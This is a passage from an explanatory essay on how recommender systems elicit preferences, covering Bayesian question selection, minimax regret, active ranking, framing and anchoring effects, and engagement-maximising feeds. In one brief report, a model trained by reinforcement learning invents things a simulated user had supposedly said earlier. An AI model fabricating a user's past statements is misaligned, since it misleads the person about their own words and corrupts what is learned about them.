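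Boroomand and Wright object to entropy for this reason. But the expected value of a query is harder to compute. A catalogue of 1,700 films has about 1.4 million pairs, and for each pair the system must work out what it would recommend after either answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, call this "computationally prohibitive" for large sets of items. They rewrite the problem so the system can improve a query by small adjustments, much as engineers train a neural network.

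The formula also evaluates each question without accounting for later ones. A question about sunlight might be useful only if followed by one about soil. Planning whole sequences would catch such cases but require even more computation.

### Choosing pairs by their value

Boroomand and Wright choose each pair by how much the user's answer is expected to improve the final recommendation. To save time, they sample possible rankings from the Plackett-Luce model and average over them.

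The designer has to define a good recommendation. For films, the designer scores a menu by how highly the user ranks the best film on it, since she will usually watch only one. For university admissions, the score is the number of top applicants on the shortlist. Under the film measure, a mixed menu can score higher than ten similar films that the average user would like, because it includes something for each kind of person the user might be.

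The test of the film version used 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by about 1,000 users. The model first learned from five random comparisons per user, then from the answers to between 10 and 50 further questions in total. Choosing the pairs by expected utility produced better menus than choosing them at random or asking nothing.

Fifty questions among 1,000 users is one for every 20 people, so most users answered none. Their recommendations could still improve somewhat, because each answer changes the item vectors that all users share. But it is surprising that so few answers would make a large difference. The model that asked no questions also changed between runs, because the researchers retrained it each time. It would be worth checking whether the gain persists in a larger test.

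A clearer test used data on 400 applicants to graduate school, each with a chance of admission between 0 and 1. The system asked a simulated decision-maker 100 questions to find the ten best applicants, and the decision-maker always preferred the applicant with the higher chance. Averaged over 100 runs, 69% of the system's final shortlist were among the ten best, compared with 49% for the best of three alternatives: picking pairs at random, picking a varied set in advance, and picking the pair whose answer the model was least sure of.

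Choosing questions to improve the shortlist found more of the right applicants than choosing questions where the model's predictions were uncertain. But the answers in both tests came from the data sets, and the simulated decision-maker never got tired or contradicted itself.

### When answers conflict

Some systems use a robust method instead of probabilities. They keep every utility function that fits the user's answers and look for a recommendation that is safe under all of them.

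*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of someone choosing a house to rent. Each house is scored on rent, distance from the centre and bedrooms, and a higher score is better on all three.

| | Rent | Distance | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 12.7 | 5 | 3 |
| House B | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| House C | 10.5 | 3 | 2 |

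The tenant's utility for a house is a weighted average of the three scores. The system doesn't have her weights, and Escamocher and colleagues note that she typically doesn't know them herself.

House A beats house C on everything, so it scores higher whatever her weights are. Researchers say that A is necessarily, or robustly, preferred to C, meaning that every utility function that has not been ruled out ranks A at least as high as C. The system can drop C without asking about it. A is not necessarily preferred to B, because B scores higher if she cares about almost nothing except rent.

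If the system has to recommend a house now, it can minimise the maximum regret. The regret of a recommendation is how much better the best alternative would have been, and the maximum is over all the weights $w$ in the set $W$ that fit her answers so far:

$$\text{maximum regret}(x) = \max_{w \in W}\, \max_{y}\, \bigl[u(y, w) - u(x, w)\bigr].$$

If the tenant cares only about rent, choosing A leaves her 13 − 12.7 = 0.3 worse off. If she cares only about distance, choosing B leaves her 5 − 3 = 2 worse off. Each is the worst case for that choice, so the system recommends A. It needs no prior, and it guarantees that she is never more than 0.3 worse off than she could have been.

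The promise fails if she gives a wrong answer. Suppose her true weights are 0.7 for rent, 0.1 for distance and 0.2 for bedrooms. House A then scores 9.99 and house B 9.80, close enough that she could easily say "B" by mistake. The system would discard all the weights under which A is better, including her true ones. It would conclude that rent has a weight of at least 0.77 and apply that to every other house. Her later answers could even contradict this one, leaving no weights that fit them all.

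A Bayesian method never rules out the truth, provided its model of errors is roughly right. For example, after a customer at the seed shop answers "X", she is 82% likely to be type 1. The shop asks another question with the same answer probabilities, and she answers "Y". The probability that she is type 1 falls to 36%, and box Y is now worth 6.56 against 5.52 for X, so the shop changes its recommendation. A robust method that treated both answers as certain would have ruled out every type.

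Bayesian methods need a prior, though, and can be too slow for a live conversation. Escamocher and colleagues propose counting contradictions instead. The system draws a large random set of possible weights and counts how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. It keeps the weights with the fewest contradictions, plus any within a chosen margin. If the best weights contradict one answer and the margin is 1, the system keeps all those that contradict at most two. It recommends a house once that house is best under all the weights it has kept.

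This works because the user's answers contradict wrong weights more often than the true ones. If the user errs with probability $\rho$ on each question, and a set of wrong weights disagrees with the true weights on $K$ of the questions, the wrong weights will have $K(1 - 2\rho)$ more contradictions on average. With 10 such questions and an error rate of 10%, the average difference is 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the true weights are very unlikely to be contradicted more often than these wrong ones.

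The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the tenant consistently overlooks the cost of commuting, her answers will agree with each other, so the system will count few or no contradictions even though it fits her answers with the wrong weights.

### How many questions it takes

Sorting $n$ items by asking about pairs takes roughly $n \log_2 n$ questions, or 664 for 100 items. Few customers would answer that many. But an optician finds the right lens among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) suggests that this is possible because the optician understands how the lenses relate to one another.

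One approach represents each item as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the system knows where all the items are. The user is also a point, but the system doesn't know where she is, only that she prefers whichever item is closer to her. If she is asked to choose between tomatoes and beans, her answer shows which side of the boundary halfway between them she is on. The same mathematics applies to the user and item vectors in matrix factorisation.

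Each answer shrinks the region where she could be. When the algorithm considers a new pair, it checks whether the halfway line between the two items crosses that region. If the line doesn't cross it, the algorithm can work out her answer without asking. Once it has ranked $k$ items, the chance that it needs to ask her to compare the next item with a given one of them is on the order of $1/k^2$.

The average number of questions needed grows in proportion to $d \log n$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the number of dimensions used to describe them. For 100 items in two dimensions, no method can guarantee the full ranking with fewer than about 24 questions. In simulations with 100 items, Jamieson and Nowak's method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. Picking pairs at random is far less efficient, since asking about a random half of the 4,950 possible pairs would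 settle the ranking at most a quarter of the time.

These figures hold only for a map with few dimensions. A shop that describes each of its 100,000 products with a vector of 50 numbers would need over a thousand answers to rank them all, even if it chose every question perfectly. In practice, the shop only has to find a few good products, and it can start with an estimate of the user's preferences based on earlier customers.

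These methods also assume that users answer correctly. If errors are random, the system can repeat a question and take the majority answer. But someone who answers wrongly once will probably give the same wrong answer when asked again. Jamieson and Nowak deal with this by asking indirectly. To check whether someone prefers tomatoes to leeks, the system asks them to compare each with beans, carrots and so on, then picks the order that most of the answers support.

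The algorithm was tested on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are. Using a two-dimensional map of the sounds, it asked about 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of the pairs in the wrong order. A map fitted to all the data got 23% wrong, so the algorithm did nearly as well as its map allowed. Still, 14.5% is around 700 questions, slightly more than ordinary sorting needs when every answer is correct.

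*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) analyses how to find the top $k$ of $n$ items. If pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the last item on the list and the first one off it, so halving the gap quadruples the number. In one case, choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the number from the order of $n^3$ to $n^2$. For 100 items that is still thousands of comparisons, which might be practical for a public poll but not for a new customer.

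### Asking people

Recommenders can also learn from choices from longer lists. *Can Trailers Help to Alleviate Popularity Bias in Choice-Based Preference Elicitation?* (Graus and Willemsen, 2016) describes a system that shows a new user ten films and asks which she would like to watch. The system moves her vector towards the film she picks, recalculates its predictions, discards the films with the lowest predictions and shows ten more, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. After nine choices, it recommends its top ten.

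In a 2015 study, users found comparing films less effort than rating them and were more satisfied with the system. They also tended to pick popular films, and the system then recommended more popular films. Their satisfaction in the lab may overstate how useful these recommendations are, since someone looking for something to watch has probably already heard of the most popular films.

Graus and Willemsen suspected that people were choosing films they recognised. In 2016 they gave 39 of 89 participants the option of watching trailers, so that less famous films would have a better chance. The groups with and without this option chose equally popular films. However, after about the fifth choice, participants who watched at least one trailer chose less popular films, relative to what was on offer.

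The randomised comparison between groups showed no effect. People who watch trailers may already be more curious about obscure films, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that information changes choices. The popularity problem it set out to solve is still a concern for any system that learns this way, because if a user picks a film because she recognises the title, the system moves her vector towards that film just as far as if she had thought about it.

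### Letting a language model ask

The methods so far choose from a fixed set of questions. A language model can write new ones, but they aren't always good. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer.

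*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adds the Bayesian loop around the language model. Its example is the game of 20 Questions, in which the system must guess a famous person. The model lists people who fit the answers so far and proposes several questions. For each question, the system estimates how uncertain the answer is, then subtracts how uncertain it would still be given the person's identity. The difference is the question's expected information gain.

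The subtraction matters for questions that nobody could answer reliably. In the paper's example, "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the system knows who the person is, so asking it gains 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing that the person is Barack Obama hardly helps to predict the answer, so asking gains only 0.01 bits.

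Choudhury and colleagues found that they couldn't rely on the language model to do the updating. Even when given the earlier answers, GPT-4o often proposed people who contradicted them, and it became overconfident as the conversation went on. Their system therefore checks each candidate against every previous answer and removes those that don't fit. This raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model. The method also improved film recommendations for simulated users, by a smaller margin.

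Bose and colleagues use a much simpler model to choose the questions. Their system decides how an assistant should write its answers. A physical therapist who asks about back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient may want plain instructions. The system learns which preferences go together from complete profiles of earlier users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. One version sorts people into types, like the two types of customer at the seed shop. It asks a new user five questions and fills in the rest of her profile using the profiles of similar people.

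A system using a belief model with about 12,000 parameters gave answers that matched users' stated preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. When two users answered a question differently, the system with the belief model asked them different next questions 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the language model.

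Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one additional question per conversation, but most of the improvement came from knowing how preferences correlate. This suggests that the system does well mainly because new users resemble earlier ones. Someone with an unusual combination of preferences would presumably get a worse profile from the same five answers.

The users here were simulated as well. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning started inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with it. Real users might object, so good results with simulated users don't guarantee that a system can interview people.

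### Better questions, same aim

A shop can use any of these methods and still only describe its customers. Choosing the pairs well just lets it predict their other answers after fewer questions.

In the admissions test, the system was meant to learn the ranking that the decision-maker already had. If a committee were as biased as Cailloux and Destercke's recruiter, the same algorithm would find the committee's favourites in fewer questions, and those favourites would reflect its bias.

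The source of the utilities also matters. The seed shop's question was worth 1.7 because the utilities were customers' own reports after a season of growing. If the shop replaced them with the probability that each type of customer buys each box, it would use the same formula to pick the question that most improves its chance of a sale. The customer would see a similar question and might well assume it was for her benefit.

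Even if the shop wants to help her, its only evidence is her answers. She may pick a familiar name over a better plant, or prefer one option when choosing between two but the other when pricing each. The error models above can correct occasional slips but not habits like these. Asking her another hundred questions in the same format would only make the shop more confident about how she answers questions in that format.

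## Why can choices fail to show what a person wants?

The gardener may tell the seed shop on Monday that she would rather grow beans than courgettes, then say the opposite on Thursday, although nothing has changed. Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people who repeatedly face the same two options often switch between them. He put this down to momentary fluctuations in how they evaluate the options.

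Random fluctuations in a person's choices tend to average out over a long record, so they do a recommender little harm. But averaging doesn't remove preference reversals, in which a person's answer changes because of how someone asks the question or describes the options.

Random errors push a group's answers towards an even split between two options, but they can't move a majority from one option to the other. If the majority does switch, the cause is probably something other than random error.

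### Different questions, different answers

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared two ways of asking people about cleaning up a polluted beach. One programme would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. According to Cailloux and Destercke, 48% of the 104 people who simply chose between the programmes picked the full clean-up.

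Another 170 people did a matching task, in which the researcher leaves one value blank, such as the cost of the full clean-up, and asks what figure would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who answers $500,000 must think the full clean-up is too expensive at $750,000, so the researcher infers that she prefers the partial one. By this measure, only 12% favoured the full clean-up.

Tversky and colleagues had predicted this gap, hypothesizing that the more prominent attribute, here pollution, counts for more when people choose than when they match. But 48% is close to an even split, so the gap could also arise if people answered more carelessly when choosing.

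A later study rules out carelessness as the whole explanation. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 1,348 people, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on health priorities. Participants first did a matching task, and later chose between treatments that their answers implied were equally good. The public chose the treatment with the lower health risk over the cheaper one 92% of the time, and the experts did so 84% of the time, whereas random choices would have split about evenly.

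A shop that asks customers to pick between two products is using choice. If it asks how much they would pay for a better product, it is using something closer to matching. The two questions could give the shop different weights for price from the same customer, and it could not tell from her answers which weight to use.

### The same outcomes in different words

Wording can also reverse an answer when the type of question stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In a second group of 155, 78% chose a one-in-three chance that nobody would die over 400 certain deaths.

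The two questions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Support for the safe programme fell from 72% to 22%, which random error can't explain. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and doctors. They attribute it to people's tendency to avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses.

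Nobody's life depended on the students' answers, so one might suspect that they didn't think very hard. But in another problem, Tversky and Kahneman found that real money made little difference. In the hypothetical version, 150 people had to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) picked the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. A different group made similar choices when they answered a modified version for real money. But when 86 people saw the totals already worked out, all of them chose the better combination.

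These people had a settled preference for more money over less, but the presentation hid it from them. A recommender could help by doing the addition. The disease problem is harder, because people can see that the two descriptions match and still not know whether to take the gamble.

### What the recommender adds

Recommender systems also influence the ratings they learn from. Many sites display a predicted rating next to each item and later ask users for their own. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's preferences. In two of them, participants gave their opinion of a television programme immediately after watching it, so they weren't guessing. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same researchers write that recommendations significantly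 influence both people's ratings and their economic behaviour. The effect is a form of anchoring, in which people's judgements move towards a number they have just seen.

Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but shifts her rating 30% of the way towards any prediction she sees. If the site displays 4.5, she will give the programme 3.45. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the site records an error of only 1.05. The site therefore looks more accurate than it is, and it then uses the 3.45 to predict what else she will like.

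The other items on the page can also affect what a person chooses. Say the seed shop sells a kit of 30 plants for £20 and a kit of 45 plants for £30. It then adds a kit of 40 plants for £32. Hardly anyone should buy the new kit, because the £30 kit has more plants and costs less. But the new kit, which psychologists call a decoy, may make the £30 kit look like a bargain and draw customers away from the £20 one. In a model that scores each kit separately, this shift will appear as a stronger preference for 45 plants.

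*Decoy Effects in Financial Service E-Sales Systems*, by Teppan, Felfernig and Isak, examines this problem on sites that sell financial products, where the range is large and complicated. Recommenders can help customers find suitable products, but controlling the psychological side effects of presenting those products is a separate task.

Decoys don't always work, though. In a field experiment covering more than 140,000 searches on a flight-comparison site, researchers added an itinerary that was clearly worse than one of the two already recommended. In general, this neither led more users to book nor shifted bookings between the original two. An engineer would have to measure the decoy effect on her own site before correcting for it, because correcting for an effect her users don't show would add an error.

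### Habits that experience doesn't correct

Even a long record of choices can fail to show what a person wants, because people may not learn from their mistakes. Erev's *Recommender Systems and Learning Traps* reports experiments in which 128 people chose between two unmarked keys 100 times. One key always paid nothing. In one version, the other key paid 1 shekel (about 25 cents) nine times out of ten and cost 10 shekels the rest of the time, an average loss of 0.1 shekels. People pressed it 58% of the time. In another version, it cost 1 shekel nine times out of ten and paid 10 the rest of the time, an average gain of 0.1 shekels. People pressed it only 27% of the time.

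After every press, they saw what both keys would have paid, so they had enough information to do better. Erev concludes that people give too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience. If people see only the result of the option they chose, a "hot stove" effect can make the problem worse. A customer whose first two packets of kale fail may never buy it again, and so never find out that she was unlucky. In the shop's log, she will look like someone who dislikes kale.

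But the participants might not have been making a mistake. The stakes were tiny, and someone who enjoys winning nine times out of ten could press the same keys as someone who neglects rare losses, so the key presses alone can't show whether a participant made a mistake.

### When there is no preference to learn

If a student's answer about the disease depends on the wording, she doesn't prefer either programme by Cailloux and Destercke's test, because a preference must hold when irrelevant details such as the wording change. She isn't indifferent either, since indifference must also hold under such changes. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning they don't rank the two programmes.

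A recommender may also fail to rank a pair because it hasn't learned enough. Cailloux and Destercke give an abstract example of each case, which we can apply to seeds. Suppose the shop scores packets on taste, yield and cheapness. All it knows about a customer is that she prefers a packet scoring (0, 0, 2) to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If it assumes that a score shared by both packets makes no difference, it can infer that she also prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). It can't infer whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2). She may have a clear preference, and the shop can ask her.

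Now suppose the shop knows exactly how another customer compares packets. He accepts one packet as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three scores and isn't 2 or more behind on the third. A (1, 1, 0) packet fails this test against a (0, 0, 2) packet because it is 2 behind on cheapness. The (0, 0, 2) packet also fails against the (1, 1, 0) packet because it is behind on both taste and yield. His rule therefore ranks neither above the other, and the shop already knows everything about how he compares them.

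If a customer has a preference the shop doesn't know, another question may be worth asking. But forcing a choice will produce an answer even when he has no preference, and the shop will use that answer to rank other products. In that case, the shop would do better to show him both packets, explain how they differ, and infer little or nothing from which one he takes.

The shop will find it difficult to tell which situation it is in. Danan and Ziegelmeyer, whose proposal Cailloux and Destercke mention, suggest testing whether a customer would pay a small price to postpone the decision. Willingness to pay suggests that she can't rank the options yet, but she might also pay for time to look something up, after which she would have a firm preference. The shop could instead ask the same question several times in each of two formats. If her answers vary within each format, she is probably making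 random errors. If they are steady within each format but differ between them, either she has no settled preference or one of the formats distorts her answers.

Thinking can also create a preference where there was none. The statistician Leonard Savage based his theory of rational choice on the axiom that a person can compare any two options. He also reported changing one of his own preferences after thinking about it more carefully.

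### One behaviour, many explanations

Even when a customer has complete and settled preferences, her choices may not show what she wants if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the shop offers courgettes and beans, always lists courgettes first, and sees the gardener buy courgettes every time. Each row below gives an explanation that fits all of these purchases.

| What she wants | How she decides | What she buys |
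|---|---|---|
| Courgettes | Takes what she wants | Courgettes |
| Beans | Takes what she doesn't want | Courgettes |
| Neither more than the other | Takes courgettes out of habit | Courgettes |
| Beans | Takes whatever is at the top | Courgettes |

The shop could move courgettes to second place. If she keeps buying them, it can rule out the explanation that she takes the top item, but the other three remain. If she switches to beans, now at the top, she may be taking the top item whether she wants beans or courgettes, or she may want whatever the shop recommends most.

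Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this happens in general. They write $R$ for what a person wants (a number for each action in each situation) and $\pi$ for her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. A "planner" $p$ turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer who knows $\pi$ completely can learn nothing more by watching her. But for any $R$, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, because a planner could ignore what she wants and always output $\pi$, as when the gardener buys out of habit.

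Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first three in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account would be longer, since it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

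Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account must be longer, and they support this with informal arguments. One part of their result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose we change the true explanation by reversing everything the person wants and making the planner aim for the opposite of those reversed wants. The behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

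Most people would reject the idea that the gardener loves beans and buys courgettes to spite herself. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. A plausible example is that people mostly try to get what they want.

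Asking the gardener what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is also behaviour. The shop has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. That is often reasonable, but her answers change with the format of the question, so the shop also has to decide which answers to trust.

The models in earlier sections make normative assumptions too. They mostly assume that a person picks the better option more often than not and makes mistakes at random. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a model may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke. In the model, each failed attempt counts as further evidence of that preference.

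Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate the problem for a video site. Each video has five features that viewers can enjoy, such as its genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each viewer has five numbers for her tastes and five for her susceptibility to the tricks. The probability that she watches a video to the end is

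$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. The two distances enter the formula in the same way. If someone swapped the labels "taste" and "weakness", every prediction about what she watches would stay the same, so a system could learn all ten numbers from her viewing history without learning which five matter to her.

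A system that knew all ten numbers and aimed for completed videos got viewers to finish about 77% of videos, compared with about 46% for a system that always picked the video closest to the viewer's tastes. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first system left viewers at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. Better prediction of viewing can therefore come with worse results for the viewer. Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas and the scale themselves, so these figures don't estimate how much harm a real site does.

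### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and introduces her to new foods she enjoys. But she can't resist Doritos, so she used to buy only a few small bags at a time. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and orders bigger bags, then more of them, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

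The company in this story only wants its customers to be happy enough to buy another pantry, so no one is trying to exploit her. The pantry fails because it was built to learn her preferences but learned what she will eat instead. Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't measure directly, so the engineer has to infer that state from the behaviour it produced.

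They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew works out how far away an object is from the time a sound takes to echo back. If the echo takes 2 seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away. If the crew wrongly assumes a speed of 1,400 metres per second, they will calculate 1,400 metres, however many echoes they record. To correct the error, they need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. The pantry similarly needs some theory of how wanting leads to eating, such as one that distinguishes impulsive from deliberate choices.

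The task is harder than the comparison with sonar suggests. A crew can check its sonar against an object at a known distance, but nobody has a preference of known strength to check a pantry against. Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and admit that no one can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption.

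### How far modest assumptions go

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about what people want and how they decide will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, because she infers from his confidence that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which motive she has, but only if we assume that she isn't trying to defeat her own aims.

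Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using several kinds of behaviour to infer what users want. A click may be nearly automatic, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more thought. If clicks don't match these more deliberate actions for some type of post, they are probably a poor guide to what users want from it. Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to similar people. Someone stocking a pantry might learn from a few hundred answers that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and teenage athletes mostly don't.

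An audit of Facebook compared how the News Feed ranked posts with which posts users said they wanted to see. The News Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. In India, it did the same to Muslim friends' posts in Hindu users' feeds. But when the researchers asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

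The evidence fits the theory that the feed had learned from automatic reactions. Users might have answered the survey with what they thought was respectable, but that wouldn't explain why the feed differed from the friend suggestions, and it might not explain the effect of time pressure. The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so together they make a stronger case than click data alone could.

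Survey answers, however, can also depend on presentation. Lyngs and colleagues note that answers vary with when people are asked, and that it isn't clear whether to trust the latest answer or an average over a day, a week or a year. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving more weight to deliberate behaviour can reduce bias without eliminating it, and that extrapolating from less and more deliberate behaviour to a perfectly deliberate choice requires a mathematical model that psychologists mostly haven't built.

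A calculation shows how much the seed shop could achieve. Suppose it shuffles courgettes and beans at random. The gardener buys courgettes 80% of the time when they come first and 40% of the time when they come second. Assume that her taste for courgettes, $t$, and the effect of position, $b$, simply add up on the log-odds scale that the models of pairwise choice use:

$$t + b = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad t - b = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41.$$

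Solving the two equations gives $t = 0.49$ and $b = 0.90$. Without the effect of position, she would buy courgettes about 62% of the time. The shop has separated a preference from an error using only behaviour and two modest assumptions: that the effects add up, and that being first in a list is no reason to want something. It could test the first assumption by trying more products and positions. It can't test the second this way, because the sales would be the same if she had good reason to trust the shop's ordering.

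Suppose the courgette packet has a much better photograph. The 0.49 then includes the photograph's effect, which more shuffling won't remove. If the shop assumes that the photograph adds between 0 and 0.3, her taste for courgettes lies between 0.19 and 0.49, so she prefers them across the whole range. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that ranges like this can be useful even when no one can work out an exact answer. But if the photograph might add as much as 0.8, the range runs from −0.31 to 0.49, and the shop can't tell which vegetable she prefers. It could then show her both packets with equally plain photographs and see which she chooses, though this also assumes that plain photographs don't mislead her.

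## What happens when a platform maximises engagement?

Engagement is how much people use a service, measured by things such as clicks, likes, viewing time or session length. Most social media companies depend on advertising revenue. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes the usual worry that companies earning money when people look at ads have a reason to favour posts that keep them looking, even if the posts are harmful.

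Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain without this incentive. They analyse a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. It can't observe how much they benefit, so it uses how long they stay as a measure.

They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and refills the bowl. He may be making the same mistake as the smart pantry that kept ordering Doritos. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, he could refill it without much worry.

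### A user of two minds

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and also decides whether to open the app.

Suppose the gardener opens a video app to watch clips about planting. If a clip appeals to system 1, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. Her session depends on four numbers:

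- $v$ is the average value of a clip to system 2 while she is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes to watch a clip.
- $q$ is the probability, after each clip, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that a clip appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

While system 2 is interested, she gains $v - W$ from each clip on average. Her interest ends with probability $1 - q$ after each clip, so it lasts for $1/(1-q)$ clips on average, and her expected gain is $(v - W)/(1 - q)$.

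After that, the clips are worth nothing to system 2, and each one costs her $W$. But she can't leave until a clip fails to appeal to system 1. She watches at least one unwanted clip with probability $p$, at least two with probability $p^2$, and so on. The expected number of unwanted clips is therefore $p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = p/(1-p)$. Adding the two parts of the session together gives

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

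If the expected utility is negative, system 2 keeps her off the app, and both figures are zero.

Now let $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. The gardener wants five clips on average and gains 1 from each, so with $p = 0$ her utility is 5. The platform then changes which clips it shows and measures session length. The table shows two ways sessions could get longer. In one, the clips become more moreish but are otherwise unchanged. In the other, $p$ stays at 0 and the clips get better, with $q$ and $v$ rising by equal amounts.

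| Average session | $p$, if clips get more moreish | Her utility | $q$ and $v$, if clips get better | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clips | 0 | 5 | 0.80 and 2.00 | 5 |
| 6 clips | 0.5 | 4 | 0.83 and 2.03 | 6.2 |
| 9 clips | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 and 2.09 | 9.8 |
| 10 clips | 5/6 | 0 | 0.90 and 2.10 | 11 |

When $p$ reaches 0.8, her sessions are 80% longer than at the start and her utility is 80% lower. If $p$ rises above 5/6, the app becomes a net loss to her, so she quits and her session length drops from 10 to 0. The platform's engineers would see engagement climb steadily until she quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

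The engineers can't tell from session length which half of the table applies. An average of 10 clips could mean a utility of 0 or of 11. An A/B test that measures only session length won't help, because it would show the same improvement in both cases. Changing who ranks the clips won't help either, because a browser plug-in written to reorder the feed for the user's benefit would have to favour the same clips if it used only her activity.

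### Moreish and good

A clip that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so a platform shouldn't necessarily remove everything that appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which value rises along with moreishness. If each clip is worth $2 + 0.8p$ to the gardener, with $q$ and $W$ as before, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 lengthens her session from 5 clips to 6 and raises her utility from 5 to 6. Past that point, she loses more from the unwanted clips than she gains from the better ones. Her utility falls to zero when $p$ is about 0.9 and she is watching between 13 and 14 clips.

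A platform that raised $p$ gradually would see nothing unusual at 0.5, where it ought to stop. If it had surveyed users early on and found them happier, it would also have good evidence that its method worked.

### What the model assumes

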